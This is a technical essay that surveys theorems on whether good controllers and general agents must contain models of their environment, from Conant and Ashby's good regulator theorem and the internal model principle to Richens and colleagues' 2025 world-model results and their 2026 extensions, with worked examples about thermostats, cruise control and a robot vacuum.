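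Thobani illustrates the extreme case with a golf putt. The state is the location of the hole, the action is the angle of the putter, and the outcome is whether the ball goes in. The ground slopes so that the ball goes in at any angle. A player who always putts at 63 degrees is then an optimal controller, and the constant angle counts as a deterministic function of the hole's location. By Conant and Ashby's standard, the putter models the location of the hole, even though its angle would be 63 degrees wherever the hole was.

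In 2016 the mathematician John Baez tried to reconstruct what Conant and Ashby had proved, but offered only "a guess about the essential core". John Wentworth quotes him in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, which repairs the result by making the controller store information for later use.

The putter's angle carries no information about the hole's location, so the theorem does not guarantee even that a good controller's actions encode anything about the state. In the conservatory they do, but only because no single action gives the right temperature in all three rows of the table. The action carries 1.58 bits about the weather if the controller takes a different action in each kind of weather, and 0.92 bits if it opens the window on both mild and sunny days. Any claim that control requires information therefore has to assume a task in which different states call for different actions.

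The proof gives even less support to the stronger claims about models. It never separates the controller's inner state from its action, so it cannot show that an inner variable guides the choice of action. It also leaves out time, because it assumes that today's weather does not affect tomorrow's and that the controller responds to each day separately. The four-row table that controlled the vacuum cleaner would count as a model by this standard, since it too gives one action for each thing sensed.

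### Cancelling a hill

Conant and Ashby considered controllers that respond to errors inferior, and used a cow's temperature regulation as an example. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect a stream of icy air sooner, so the blood warms up without cooling first. Conant and Ashby concluded that control by error must leave some variation in the outcome. The cruise control described earlier seems to support this, since it settled slightly below the set speed on a steady hill.

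Engineers can remove this lasting error by adding one component. With $r$ for the set speed, $p$ for the actual speed and $o$ for the extra throttle, as before, the new rule is

$$o = c\,(r - p) + m, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = b\,(r - p)$$

The quantity $m$ is extra throttle. It grows while the car is too slow and shrinks while the car is too fast, so it stops changing only when the error is zero. By then it equals $-d/k$, which exactly cancels the effect of the hill. Here $d$ is the hill's effect on the car's speed, and $k$ is how strongly the car responds to the throttle. The speed still dips when the hill begins, but then returns fully to the set value. Engineers call this integral control, because $m$ adds up past errors. Wonham (2018) explains in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that feedback alone can shrink the final error only by reacting very strongly, whereas a controller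 with the right added component can bring it to exactly zero, even if the machine differs somewhat from what the designer assumed.

Now put the car on a rolling road, with a crest every 20 seconds. Integral control cannot keep the speed constant here, because the throttle would have to keep changing and $m$ changes only when there is an error. The controller needs a component that moves by itself:

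$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \omega n + b\,(r - p), \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = -\omega m$$

When the error is zero, $m$ and $n$ form an oscillator, and $m$ follows a sine wave that repeats every $2\pi/\omega$ seconds. The designer sets $\omega$ to 0.314 per second, so the wave repeats every 20 seconds to match the hills. Errors early in the journey adjust the height and timing of the wave until it cancels the effect of the slopes. From then on, the speed stays constant and the oscillator runs without correction. If the road changes so that a crest comes every 25 seconds, the error returns.

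The internal model principle generalises these cases. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published it for linear systems in 1976, and Wonham's later version covers any system that has a finite number of states and changes in steps by a fixed rule. He divides the system into the controller, the "plant" (the thing under control, here the car) and the "exosystem" (an outside source of disturbances or moving targets, here the road).

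Wonham assumes that regulation becomes perfect, meaning the error is exactly zero from some time on. He assumes that once everything has settled, the state of the outside world determines the states of the plant and the controller. He also assumes error feedback, meaning the controller receives a signal from outside only when there is an error. While the error is zero, the controller's next state therefore depends only on its present one. Finally, he assumes detectability, which means that someone watching the controller's states for long enough could work out which state the outside world had started in.

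He then proves that each state of the outside world goes with its own state of the controller, and that the two change in step. If $\alpha$ is the rule by which the world changes, $\beta$ is the rule by which the controller changes while there is no error, and $f(w)$ is the controller state that goes with world state $w$, then

$$\beta(f(w)) = f(\alpha(w)), \qquad \text{and } f(w_1) = f(w_2) \text{ only if } w_1 = w_2$$

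In words, running the controller forward one step gives the state that matches the world one step later. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, goes through the proof that the match is one to one. Suppose two different places on the rolling road matched the same controller state. With no error coming in, the controller would then go through the same states in both cases. Nobody watching it could ever tell which place the car had started from, and detectability rules that out.

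An analyst can always satisfy detectability by merging any states of the world that make no difference to the controller. According to the explanation on the forum, for some systems this merges all the states into one, which makes the match trivial.

### Which controllers the principle covers

The assumption of error feedback excludes some good controllers. A car with a tilt sensor could cancel a hill's effect by opening the throttle by $-d/k$ as soon as the road tilted, with no memory and no oscillator. Conant and Ashby considered this kind of reflexive policy more advanced because it responds to the cause of an error before the error occurs. But it depends on an accurate value of $k$. If a heavy load makes the car respond a tenth less strongly to the throttle, a tenth of the hill's effect remains.

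Wonham has a further result for such cases. If regulation stays perfect when the properties of the world, the plant and the controller vary, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model. The proof requires the variations to be rich enough to take the outside world and the plant through all their states. So an engineer needs the oscillator if the error must vanish for every load, but not if a small error is acceptable.

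Perfect regulation is itself a strong assumption. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that when there is noise and the target allows some margin, the controller has to keep responding to stay within the margin. It never runs by itself, so the theorem does not apply to it. They also find it hard to justify the assumption that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of everything else. An ordinary thermostat, the device with which Kennaway began his argument, violates both conditions, so the principle does not apply to it. It switches in response to its sensor while the room is still comfortable, and in the same weather the room can be at 20 degrees with the heating either on or off.

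Where the principle applies, it gives much more than Conant and Ashby's theorem. If somebody cut off the error signal on the rolling road, the oscillator would keep supplying the right throttle for the hills, even though nothing was sensing them. The oscillator's state tracks the car's place in the cycle of hills, and the throttle depends on that state, so it is a state representation in use. The oscillator also predicts the disturbance, in the sense that it keeps running correctly by itself. But it does not work out what would happen at a different throttle position, so it is not the kind of predictive model a planner has. It copies the road and contains no description of the car, which is the system under control and the one Conant and Ashby's title refers to.

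Wonham introduces the principle by quoting Craik on internal models and Mark Twain, whose teacher on the Mississippi told him to steer by the shape of the river in his head. But he ends by saying that the principle captures only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves learning, adaptation and real problem-solving open.

### The bicycle spring and the rock

Thobani accepts the mathematics of the internal model principle but objects to its definition of a model. Under that definition, a controller is a model if it runs by its own rule and matches the outside world one to one. Thobani argues that things that are plainly not models also meet these conditions.

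Thobani's first counterexample is the suspension spring of a bicycle. The outside world is the ground under the front wheel, described by its height and the change in height to the next step. The spring is the controller, and regulation is perfect whenever the bicycle is level. Thobani stipulates that each change in height is half the one before, until the change is less than 0.1 and the ground becomes flat. If the ground first rises by 0.8 units, it then rises by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 before staying level. Higher ground compresses the spring more, so each height corresponds to one spring length, and the length changes by a rule that mirrors the ground's. Once the ground is flat, the force on the spring stops changing, which Thobani treats as the absence of an error signal. All the assumptions hold, so the spring is a model of the ground by the principle's definition.

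Thobani gives two reasons for rejecting that conclusion. First, the spring does not use the match to predict anything, since its length follows the ground only because the ground pushes on it. Second, nobody could run the spring without the ground to find out what the terrain will do next. The second reason also distinguishes the spring from integral control. On a steady hill, $m$ stays constant, much as the spring's length does on flat ground. But if the incoming signal stops, $m$ keeps its value, whereas a spring lifted off the ground returns to its resting length.

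This suggests changing the definition to require that the outside world has no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. The change excludes the spring and keeps the oscillator. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle to show that brains contain models rarely check whether the brain is cut off from the world in this way. His more serious objection is that the new definition still admits absurd cases, such as a rock on a beach.

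A wave reaches the beach every hour, and high waves alternate with low ones. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, out of reach of later waves. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed, where the rock stays. The rock's radioactivity declines in a regular way, so it serves as a clock. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, a follow-up by the writer of the forum explanation, simplifies the example by noting only whether the number of hours since the first wave is even or odd. High waves come at even hours if the rock is on the beach and at odd hours if it is on the seabed.

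| | Rock on the beach | Rock on the seabed |
|---|---|---|
| Even hour | High wave | Low wave |
| Odd hour | Low wave | High wave |

We can treat "beach and even" and "seabed and odd" as one state of the rock, and the other two combinations as another. The rock then alternates between two states exactly as the waves do, and no wave has affected it since the first, so it satisfies the repaired definition even though it regulates nothing.

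Thobani again objects that the rock does not use the match, and adds that nobody else could use it either. A clock that never repeats has infinitely many states, so reading the waves from the rock would require an infinite list of which clock states to group together, unless the states in a group had something else in common. In the simplified version they do, so this second objection is weaker there. A person with a Geiger counter and a record of the rock's starting radioactivity could work out the hour, see whether it was even, note where the rock lay and forecast the next wave. That person would then have a model, and the rock would be part of it. The lack of a user is therefore the better reason for denying that the rock alone is a model, and it fits Thobani's own definition.

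*Seven Ways* makes the same point with a simpler example. Two accurate clocks in different towns match one to one, so each is a model of the other by the principle's definition, even though breaking one would not affect the other. The principle does not require a controller to affect its environment at all. It also does not cover the states in which things have gone wrong, and an agent that has to get from a bad state to a good one would seem to need a model of those too.

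These examples show that something can satisfy the principle's conditions without being a model in any useful sense. They don't count against calling the oscillator a model, because its output drives the throttle. But we know the controller uses the match because we can trace the signal from the oscillator to the engine. The theorem doesn't establish this.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

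Another response to the rock and the spring is to accept that almost anything can count as having a model, and to say exactly what this involves. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensory input. Their proof does not require perfect information, error feedback or a controller that runs by itself. It applies both to an agent that regulates a room and to an organism that regulates its own temperature. It assumes that time passes in discrete steps and that nothing happens at random.

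For example, a thermostat might control a room's temperature in whole degrees. Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the heating is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and turns the heating on at 19 or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and leaves it unchanged at 20. The observer decides that the goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees.

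If the heating is on and the room is at 19, the system goes through four situations and then repeats them:

$$(\text{on}, 19) \to (\text{on}, 20) \to (\text{off}, 21) \to (\text{off}, 20) \to (\text{on}, 19)$$

Virgo and colleagues call these four pairs a regulating set. Every pair in the set satisfies the goal and leads to another pair in the set, so a system that starts inside never leaves. They define a good regulator as an agent for which at least one such set exists.

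The interpretation map takes each inner state of the agent to the set of environment states that the observer will say the agent believes possible. If $Q$ is the regulating set, $x$ a state of the agent and $y$ a state of the environment, the map is

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in Q \,\}$$

For the thermostat, $\psi(\text{on}) = \{19, 20\}$ and $\psi(\text{off}) = \{20, 21\}$. When the heating is on, the observer says that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees.

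To be consistent, these beliefs have to change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 and that the heating was on would expect 20 or 21 a minute later. If the sensor then read 21, the person would conclude that the room was at 21. The thermostat would switch off, and the belief that goes with "off" is "20 or 21", which includes the right answer. If the sensor read 20, the person would conclude that the room was at 20, while the thermostat would stay on and have the belief "19 or 20". The thermostat's new belief is vaguer than the person's in both cases. Virgo and colleagues allow this because they let a reasoner forget details it does not need, but they do not let a belief rule out anything that the evidence leaves possible.

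The theorem is that the system never leaves a given set of pairs if and only if the beliefs read off from that set update consistently. If all the pairs also satisfy the goal, then the agent, as the observer describes it, always believes that its goal is satisfied. The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set written in another notation.

The observer has a lot of freedom in choosing them. Suppose the goal is to keep the room between 18 and 22 degrees. The four pairs are still a regulating set, but so is a larger set of eight, in which the heating can be on at any temperature from 18 to 21 and off at any from 19 to 22. With the larger set, the belief that goes with "on" is that the temperature is 18, 19, 20 or 21. Both interpretations are consistent, even though the thermostat is the same. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They treat a model as part of a stance that an observer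 takes towards a system, although the regularities that make the stance possible are in the system itself. The interpretation can also use a different environment from the one the agent is in. If the same thermostat would also work in a house with a different boiler, an observer could just as consistently interpret it as having a model of that house.

Some of the beliefs that the theorem attributes are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can say that it always believes the door is in some acceptable position. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's inner state changes with each discovery, and the attributed beliefs would reflect what the detective knows. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a controller should begin by building a model, because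 some controllers, such as a doorstop, can be designed without one.

The theorem does guarantee a form of encoded information, though it may be empty. Anyone who knows that the system is in the regulating set can use the agent's state to narrow down the environment to $\psi(x)$. This rules out one of three temperatures for the thermostat and nothing for the doorstop. The thermostat's switch also guides what the device does, since flipping it by hand would turn the heating on or off, so it counts as a state representation. But we know that from how a thermostat works, not from the theorem, which a system could satisfy even if its inner states had no effect on its actions.

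The theorem is no evidence that the agent predicts anything. In the example, the observer worked out that a heated room at 19 or 20 degrees would be at 20 or 21 a minute later, while the thermostat only compared a reading with two numbers. Virgo and colleagues suggest that their work could be groundwork for attempts to extract a model from an agent trained on many tasks, such as a 2025 theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues. That theorem starts from what the agent can achieve across a range of goals instead of from its success at a single one.

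## Theorems about agents that can pursue many goals

A device with a single job, such as a thermostat, can often do it well without containing much information about its surroundings. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) considered agents that accept any goal from a large set and do nearly as well on each as any agent could. They proved that an observer who sees only such an agent's choices can work out the transition probabilities of its environment to within a known error. This observer is therefore not free to choose which beliefs to attribute to the agent, as Virgo and colleagues' observer was with a thermostat.

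### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and a transition function that stays the same over time. The agent senses the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The robot vacuum cleaner's flat would qualify if the robot could sense the dirt in both rooms and the position of the door, and if dirt kept falling and somebody kept opening and shutting the door.

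The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these. For a robot, "clean the kitchen, then clean the bedroom, then return to the charger" has three sub-goals, so its depth is three. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. If the robot may clean the rooms in either order, there are two sequences, and it succeeds by completing either one.

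The agent is a policy that takes the goal as an extra input and never chooses at random. It has a failure rate δ, which means that for every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 45% of the time.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and $\hat P$ the outsider's estimate of it. For any $n$ greater than 1,

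$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 on goals up to depth 51, the error bound is $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.105, so the estimated probability lies between 0.39 and 0.61. At depth 201 the bound is half as large, about 0.053. The bound is looser for an agent that fails more often, rising to 0.141 at depth 51 when δ = 0.5.

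### Reading a probability from a choice

The robot's worn brush cleans a dirty floor nine times in ten. An outsider who does not know this can find it out by giving the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Stay put for one step. Then suck up dirt from the kitchen floor on ten occasions, with the floor coming clean at most $k$ times.
- Go through the door first. Then do the same ten tries, with the floor coming clean more than $k$ times.

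The robot's first action commits it to one alternative. After that it can't influence whether the brush works, so its best chance of success is the chance that ten tries turn out as required.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Go through the door |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Go through the door |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Stay put |
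| 10 | 1 | 0 | Stay put |

The best choice flips at $k = 9$, and dividing 9 by the ten tries gives 0.9. The outsider only needs the robot's first action for each value of $k$, so the robot never has to clean anything. Asking about every combination of state, action and next state yields the whole transition function. Even a small world requires many questions, since 20 states and 5 actions make 2,000 combinations.

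The flip point is the median number of successes, which always differs from the number of tries times $P$ by at most one, so more tries give a finer estimate of $P$. Each try uses two sub-goals, one for sucking at the dirty floor and one for the result. The first action adds one more, so depth 51 corresponds to 25 tries.

An imperfect agent may flip in the wrong place, but only where the two alternatives are almost equally good. With δ = 0.1, the robot cannot choose wrongly anywhere in the table, because the worse alternative never offers at least 90% of the better one's chance. With δ = 0.5, it could still go through the door at $k = 9$, where the chances are 0.35 and 0.65. The outsider would then see the flip at 10 and conclude that the brush always works.

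### Goals one step away

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent does not need the transition function if all its goals concern only the next step. A robot that must have the floor clean after one step needs to know only that sucking is more likely to achieve this than any other action. It makes the same choice whether the brush works 90% of the time or 20%.

Their second theorem states that the policy of even a perfect agent of this kind may put no limit on any transition probability. To prove it, they imagine an environment where every action has the same effect. All choices are then equally good whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices cannot rule any of them out. In most environments the policy would reveal a little more, such as that sucking is at least as likely as waiting to clean the floor, but many different transition functions produce the same ranking of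 actions.

The two theorems differ in repetition. Over ten tries, a brush that works nine times in ten should succeed about nine times, and one that works twice in ten about twice, so a goal can have a threshold between those counts. "Depth" here mostly measures how often the agent has to try the same thing, and much less how far it has to look ahead like a chess player.

### An experiment with agents that fail some goals

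Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agents first explored at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. At every length of exploration, the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered much of the transition function. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

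| Greatest goal depth | After 500 steps | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.160 | 0.088 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error up to a depth of about 50 and made little difference after that. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates of the environment. An agent that takes 10,000 random steps tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. An estimate of a one-in-five chance from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03, which is almost exactly the error in the last column. Agents with more experience could also handle deeper goals at a given average failure rate, and the error fell roughly inversely with the square root of that depth, as the theorem suggests.

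However, all these agents were model-based, although the extraction method used only their choices. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent designed to have one, but not that an agent trained in some other way would contain one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) takes up that question for agents trained by a model-free method. These agents learn a value for each action under each goal. An action's value is the average value of the situations it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that sucking can leave the floor clean, leave it dirty or jam the brush, and that under one goal these results are worth 10, 0 and 5. If the agent values sucking at 7, the probabilities could be 0.7, 0.3 and 0, but they could also be 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The agent's value for sucking under a second goal, where only a jammed brush is worth anything, would distinguish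 the two. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* proposes that a rich enough set of goals leaves only one possible transition function, and reports recovering accurate models from agents even with very few goals. The method uses the agent's values, which hold more information than the agent's choices.

### Agents that toss coins or are competent only in places

The original theorem requires an agent that never acts at random and never does badly at any goal in the set. Hardly any real agent meets both conditions, and several papers from 2026 relax them.

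Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows the agent to choose at random. The outsider now looks for the value of $k$ at which the agent becomes more likely to choose "at most $k$". An agent that always tossed a coin between the two alternatives would fail no more than half the time, but its choices would carry no information about the brush, so Cifuentes requires a failure rate below 0.5. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For the transition that happens half the time, with δ = 0.1 and depth 51, the bound is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for an agent that never chooses at random.

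Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows random choices too, and replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on the average. He treats each question as a bet. If the better alternative succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + m$, the worse one with probability $\tfrac12 - m$, and the agent picks the worse one with probability $w$, then its regret on that bet, as a fraction of the best possible success, is

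$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

At $k = 8$ in the brush example, $m$ is 0.24, and a robot that chooses wrongly one time in ten has a regret of about 0.06. If the better alternative had only a 51% chance of success, choosing wrongly half the time would give a regret of just 0.02. Low average regret therefore rules out frequent mistakes when one alternative is much more likely to succeed, but allows them when the chances are nearly equal, which happens only near the flip point. The result still holds if an agent fails some goals completely. However, Nayebi's error bound includes a term at least as large as the average regret, and longer goals do not reduce that term. In the original theorem, by contrast, the error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows, even for an agent with a fixed failure rate.

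An agent that is competent on average may still fail at some goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent is not competent at a set of goals, it is possible to construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Someone who has only the policy therefore cannot determine every transition probability. The model is often hardest to identify at rare transitions and at bottlenecks, which are states that an agent has to pass through to reach others, according to the paper.

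An agent may also have no reason to learn about some actions. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, consider only "affordances", the actions that can achieve their purpose in the agent's present situation. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot hand beside the block but not for one across the room. They prove that an agent which plans well over long tasks with its afforded actions encodes a partial model covering just those actions. If $\zeta$ is the most by which the agent's chance of success normally falls short, the typical size of the error is

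$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}}$$

which is about 0.08 for $\zeta = 0.1$ and $n = 50$. The agent may exceed $\zeta$ on some tasks. As long as it does so on fewer than half, the chance of a much larger error falls exponentially with $n$.

Khetarpal and colleagues also tested whether partial models help a planner. A language model predicted what a simulated robot arm's actions would do to blocks on a table, and a search program used the predictions to plan. With three blocks to bring together and four simulations per search, the program never found a rewarding arrangement when it considered every action. When a language model first picked out the feasible actions, the arm finished in five steps on average. The test had only four runs of each kind, and the researchers supplied the partial model through their instructions to the language model. The result supports using partial models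 in planning but does not test the theorem, because nobody extracted a model from a policy.

### What an agent must remember

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent senses the whole state, and left open how their theorem would change under partial observability. Cifuentes answered that the result still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent.

To see why, imagine that the vacuum cleaner's sensors have all failed. If it moves and sucks at random for long enough, it will suck at a dirty kitchen floor ten times, and each time the brush will work with probability 0.9. The goals set no time limit, so this robot is as likely to succeed as one with working sensors. It needs knowledge only for its first action, which chooses between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$". It may achieve its goal without registering that it has done so. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking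 too long could make the result false. Defining goals by what the agent senses could also make it false, because if all states produce the same observation, an agent can be perfect at every goal about observations whatever the transition function is.

Nayebi does define goals by what the agent senses, and gets a different kind of result. His agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to certain observations. Suppose the robot is on a clean kitchen floor and has to bet on whether it would find dirt in the bedroom. The chance is 75% if it has not been there for an hour, and 25% if it has just cleaned the room. Its sensors give the same readings in both cases, so a robot without memory must bet the same way in both. Whether it always bets on dirt, always bets against it or tosses a coin, its average regret over the two cases is one third. Any robot with lower average regret must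 have a memory that differs between the two cases, and its bets must depend on that difference.

That result supports a stronger claim than recovering a transition function does, because it shows that the agent uses a representation of state. One bit is enough for that representation here, as it was for the robot that had to clean both rooms and then park.

Simple bets do not show how strongly the agent's memory favours one outcome. A robot should bet on dirt whether the chance is 60% or 90%, so its bet cannot distinguish the two. Nayebi proves that in some environments no bet of this kind reveals the difference. An outsider can narrow down the chance by offering a lottery with known odds as the alternative. If the robot chooses the bet on dirt over a lottery with a 65% chance of winning, but chooses a lottery with a 75% chance over the bet, it is treating the chance of dirt as between 65%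 and 75%.

### Causes and counterfactuals

A transition function may not show which parts of the world affect which others. For example, it could record that patients tend to develop a fever and a rash on the same night, but not whether the fever causes the rash. An agent can pursue any goal in an unchanging environment without knowing that, but it needs to know if somebody introduces a drug that prevents fevers.

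An earlier theorem covers agents with a single goal in a changing environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that the agent knows what has changed and must do well without relearning. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment.

Their proof also works by finding the point where a choice changes. Suppose a doctor has to guess, without an examination, whether a patient has a certain disease. Usually 20% of patients have it, so the best guess is no. Now the doctor learns that an outbreak has infected a fraction $q$ of the ward at random. The share of patients with the disease becomes $q + 0.2(1-q)$, which reaches one half at $q = 0.375$. An outsider who sees the doctor's guess change at that point can work backwards to the original 20%. The outsider can then repeat this for a ward where a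 drug has suppressed every fever. If the guess still changes at $q = 0.375$, suppressing the fever makes no difference to the disease; otherwise, fever must affect it.

Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all environments, an agent that copes perfectly with every such change, and with every random mixture of them, reveals the whole network of causes behind its payoff, including the probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how widely the payoff varies but not its average. If the agent's regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities is proportional to it, and weak causes may be missing from the network. Richens and Everitt present the result as a more precise version of the good regulator theorem, which allows a controller that ignores the state entirely.

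The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including ones they cannot observe. It also covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, such as a diagnosis, which does not alter the disease. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to decisions that do alter it.

The theorem yields an account of what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way, but Nayebi points out that even perfect performance on the goals he considers would leave open what would have happened had it acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose the robot can suck or scrub, and each cleans the floor nine times in ten. In one flat, the failures come from momentary dips in the mains voltage that would stop either tool. In another, each tool has its own independent fault. If the robot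 has just sucked at the floor and failed, scrubbing at that moment would certainly have failed too in the first flat, but would have worked with probability 0.9 in the second. Yet the two flats have the same transition function, and the robot can use only one tool at a time, so the same policy is best in both. Answering such counterfactual questions requires a further assumption about what produces the failures.

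### Whether the goals already contain the prediction

Each question in the extraction method is a bet on how often something will happen. A critic can reasonably object that this assumes the conclusion, because if an agent bets well on the frequency of every transition, its choices will contain information about those frequencies. The example of the blind robot strengthens the objection, because the robot only has to judge which count is more likely and needs no skill at navigating or using the brush.

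Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small set of simple either-or tasks, roughly $n$ for each transition, rather than all the goals up to depth $n$. Cifuentes makes the tasks simpler still. With ten tries, a goal in the original proof has 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures, divided between the two alternatives. His version has only two sequences, one of all successes and one of all failures.

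For example, the robot might choose between cleaning the floor on $r$ tries in a row and failing to clean it on a single try. The chance of a single failure is 0.1, while the chance of twenty-one successes in a row is 0.109 and of twenty-two is 0.098, so a perfect agent switches to the single failure at twenty-two. From that switch alone, an outsider can tell that the brush works with probability between 0.897 and 0.901. This method's error also shrinks faster with goal depth, roughly as $(\log n)/n$.

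Choices of this kind also arise outside proofs. A courier firm considering a contract with a penalty for more than two late deliveries out of fifty has to judge whether it will exceed that threshold. An agent that could take on any goal would have to handle such choices too.

The reply shows that the theorem needs far fewer goals than its statement suggests, but the goals in this smaller set are all bets, and so still predictions. An agent could clean, fetch and navigate well but do badly at bets on long runs of successes, and the theorem would not apply to it. Nayebi accepts this limit. He builds his proofs on bets, and remarks that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. On this view, what an agent must encode depends on the tasks at which people have found it competent. Whether agents that are competent at ordinary tasks are also competent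 at the bets is an empirical question. The experiment with 20 states does not answer it, because those agents worked out their bets from a stored transition function.

### From "encoded in the policy" to "no model-free path"

On the poster for their paper, Richens, Abel and colleagues summed up one consequence as "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which is a stronger claim than their theorem proves. They also used the poster to recommend that researchers concentrate on learning good world models.

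The theorem applies to a competent agent however it became competent. If a model-free method produced a general agent, the theorem would imply that the agent's policy encoded the transition function. The theorem does not rule out such a method. In a small-scale example from *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, agents learned by a model-free method, and an accurate model could still be recovered from their values. Designers may have good reasons to build in an explicit model, such as letting the agent learn from less experience, but those reasons don't follow from the theorem.

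Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table with the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy all the conditions of their theorem. Its entries would include "go through the door" for $k = 8$ and "stay put" for $k = 9$. An outsider could calculate from these entries that the brush works nine times in ten, but an agent using the table would only look up actions, without making that calculation.

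Like the table for chess, this one could not exist in practice, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. A transition function and a planner would do the same job in far less space, so they are a plausible guess about what a very general agent contains. But this argument depends on the agent's limited size, which is not an assumption of the theorem. The argument also allows designs between a full table and a planner. For the bets in the proof, a robot could store the number 0.9 and compare it with $k$ divided by the number of tries. This number would be a predictive model of the brush, since it gives the likely result of sucking and the robot uses it to choose, but the robot would never run a simulation.

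Whether or not an agent uses the transition function it encodes, anyone who trained an agent that met the theorem's conditions could extract that function by querying it, without collecting any more data. The training must therefore have supplied at least enough information to determine the function to the accuracy with which it can be extracted. Richens and colleagues conclude that nobody can train an agent with a guarantee of near-best performance on long goals in an environment that nobody can learn to predict well. An agent there would have to keep learning while it acted.

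## What single tasks, missing information and limited memory require

An outsider can recover an environment's transition function from an agent that does well at many goals. An agent with a single task reveals much less about its environment, so it may not need to contain much information about it. What it needs depends on how much of the state it can sense, how much it can store and how many situations it must handle.

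### The information in one policy

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, asked how much an outsider learns about an unknown environment from being told the best policy for it. The environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions. The agent senses the whole state, has no memory, always takes the same action in the same state, and tries to maximize its reward. The outsider initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Being told the best policy gives the outsider $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, for any reward that depends only on the state and is not the same in every state.

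An example with two states and two actions shows why. Suppose a robot is either on or off its charger, has two unmarked buttons, A and B, and earns a reward whenever it is on the charger. Four numbers describe this environment: the chance, for each state and button, that the robot will be on the charger at the next step. The best policy is to press the button with the higher chance in each state, so there are four possible policies. All four are equally likely to be best, because for every environment in which A is better in a given state, there is another in which A and B have swapped effects in that state. Learning which policy is best therefore gives two bits of information.

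The general proof uses the same swap. There are $m^n$ policies, and exchanging the effects of actions turns any environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best. Most of the paper is a proof that ties between policies have probability zero.

The policy gives the outsider only two bits of information about the four probabilities, showing which button is better but not by how much. If A is the better button when the robot is off its charger, the outsider's best guess of A's chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the guess for B falls to 1/3.

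With 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives $20 \log_2 5$, or about 46 bits. Specifying the environment takes 1,900 numbers, because each of the 100 state-action pairs needs probabilities for 19 of the 20 possible next states, and the last probability follows because all 20 add up to one. An exact probability can take infinitely many bits to write down, so a fair comparison requires rounding. If every probability is a multiple of one tenth, each pair has about 20 million possible sets of probabilities, which takes about 24 bits per pair to specify, or about 2,400 bits in all. The best policy supplies about a fiftieth of that. An outsider would need the best policies for at least 53 different rewards to determine even this rounded description.

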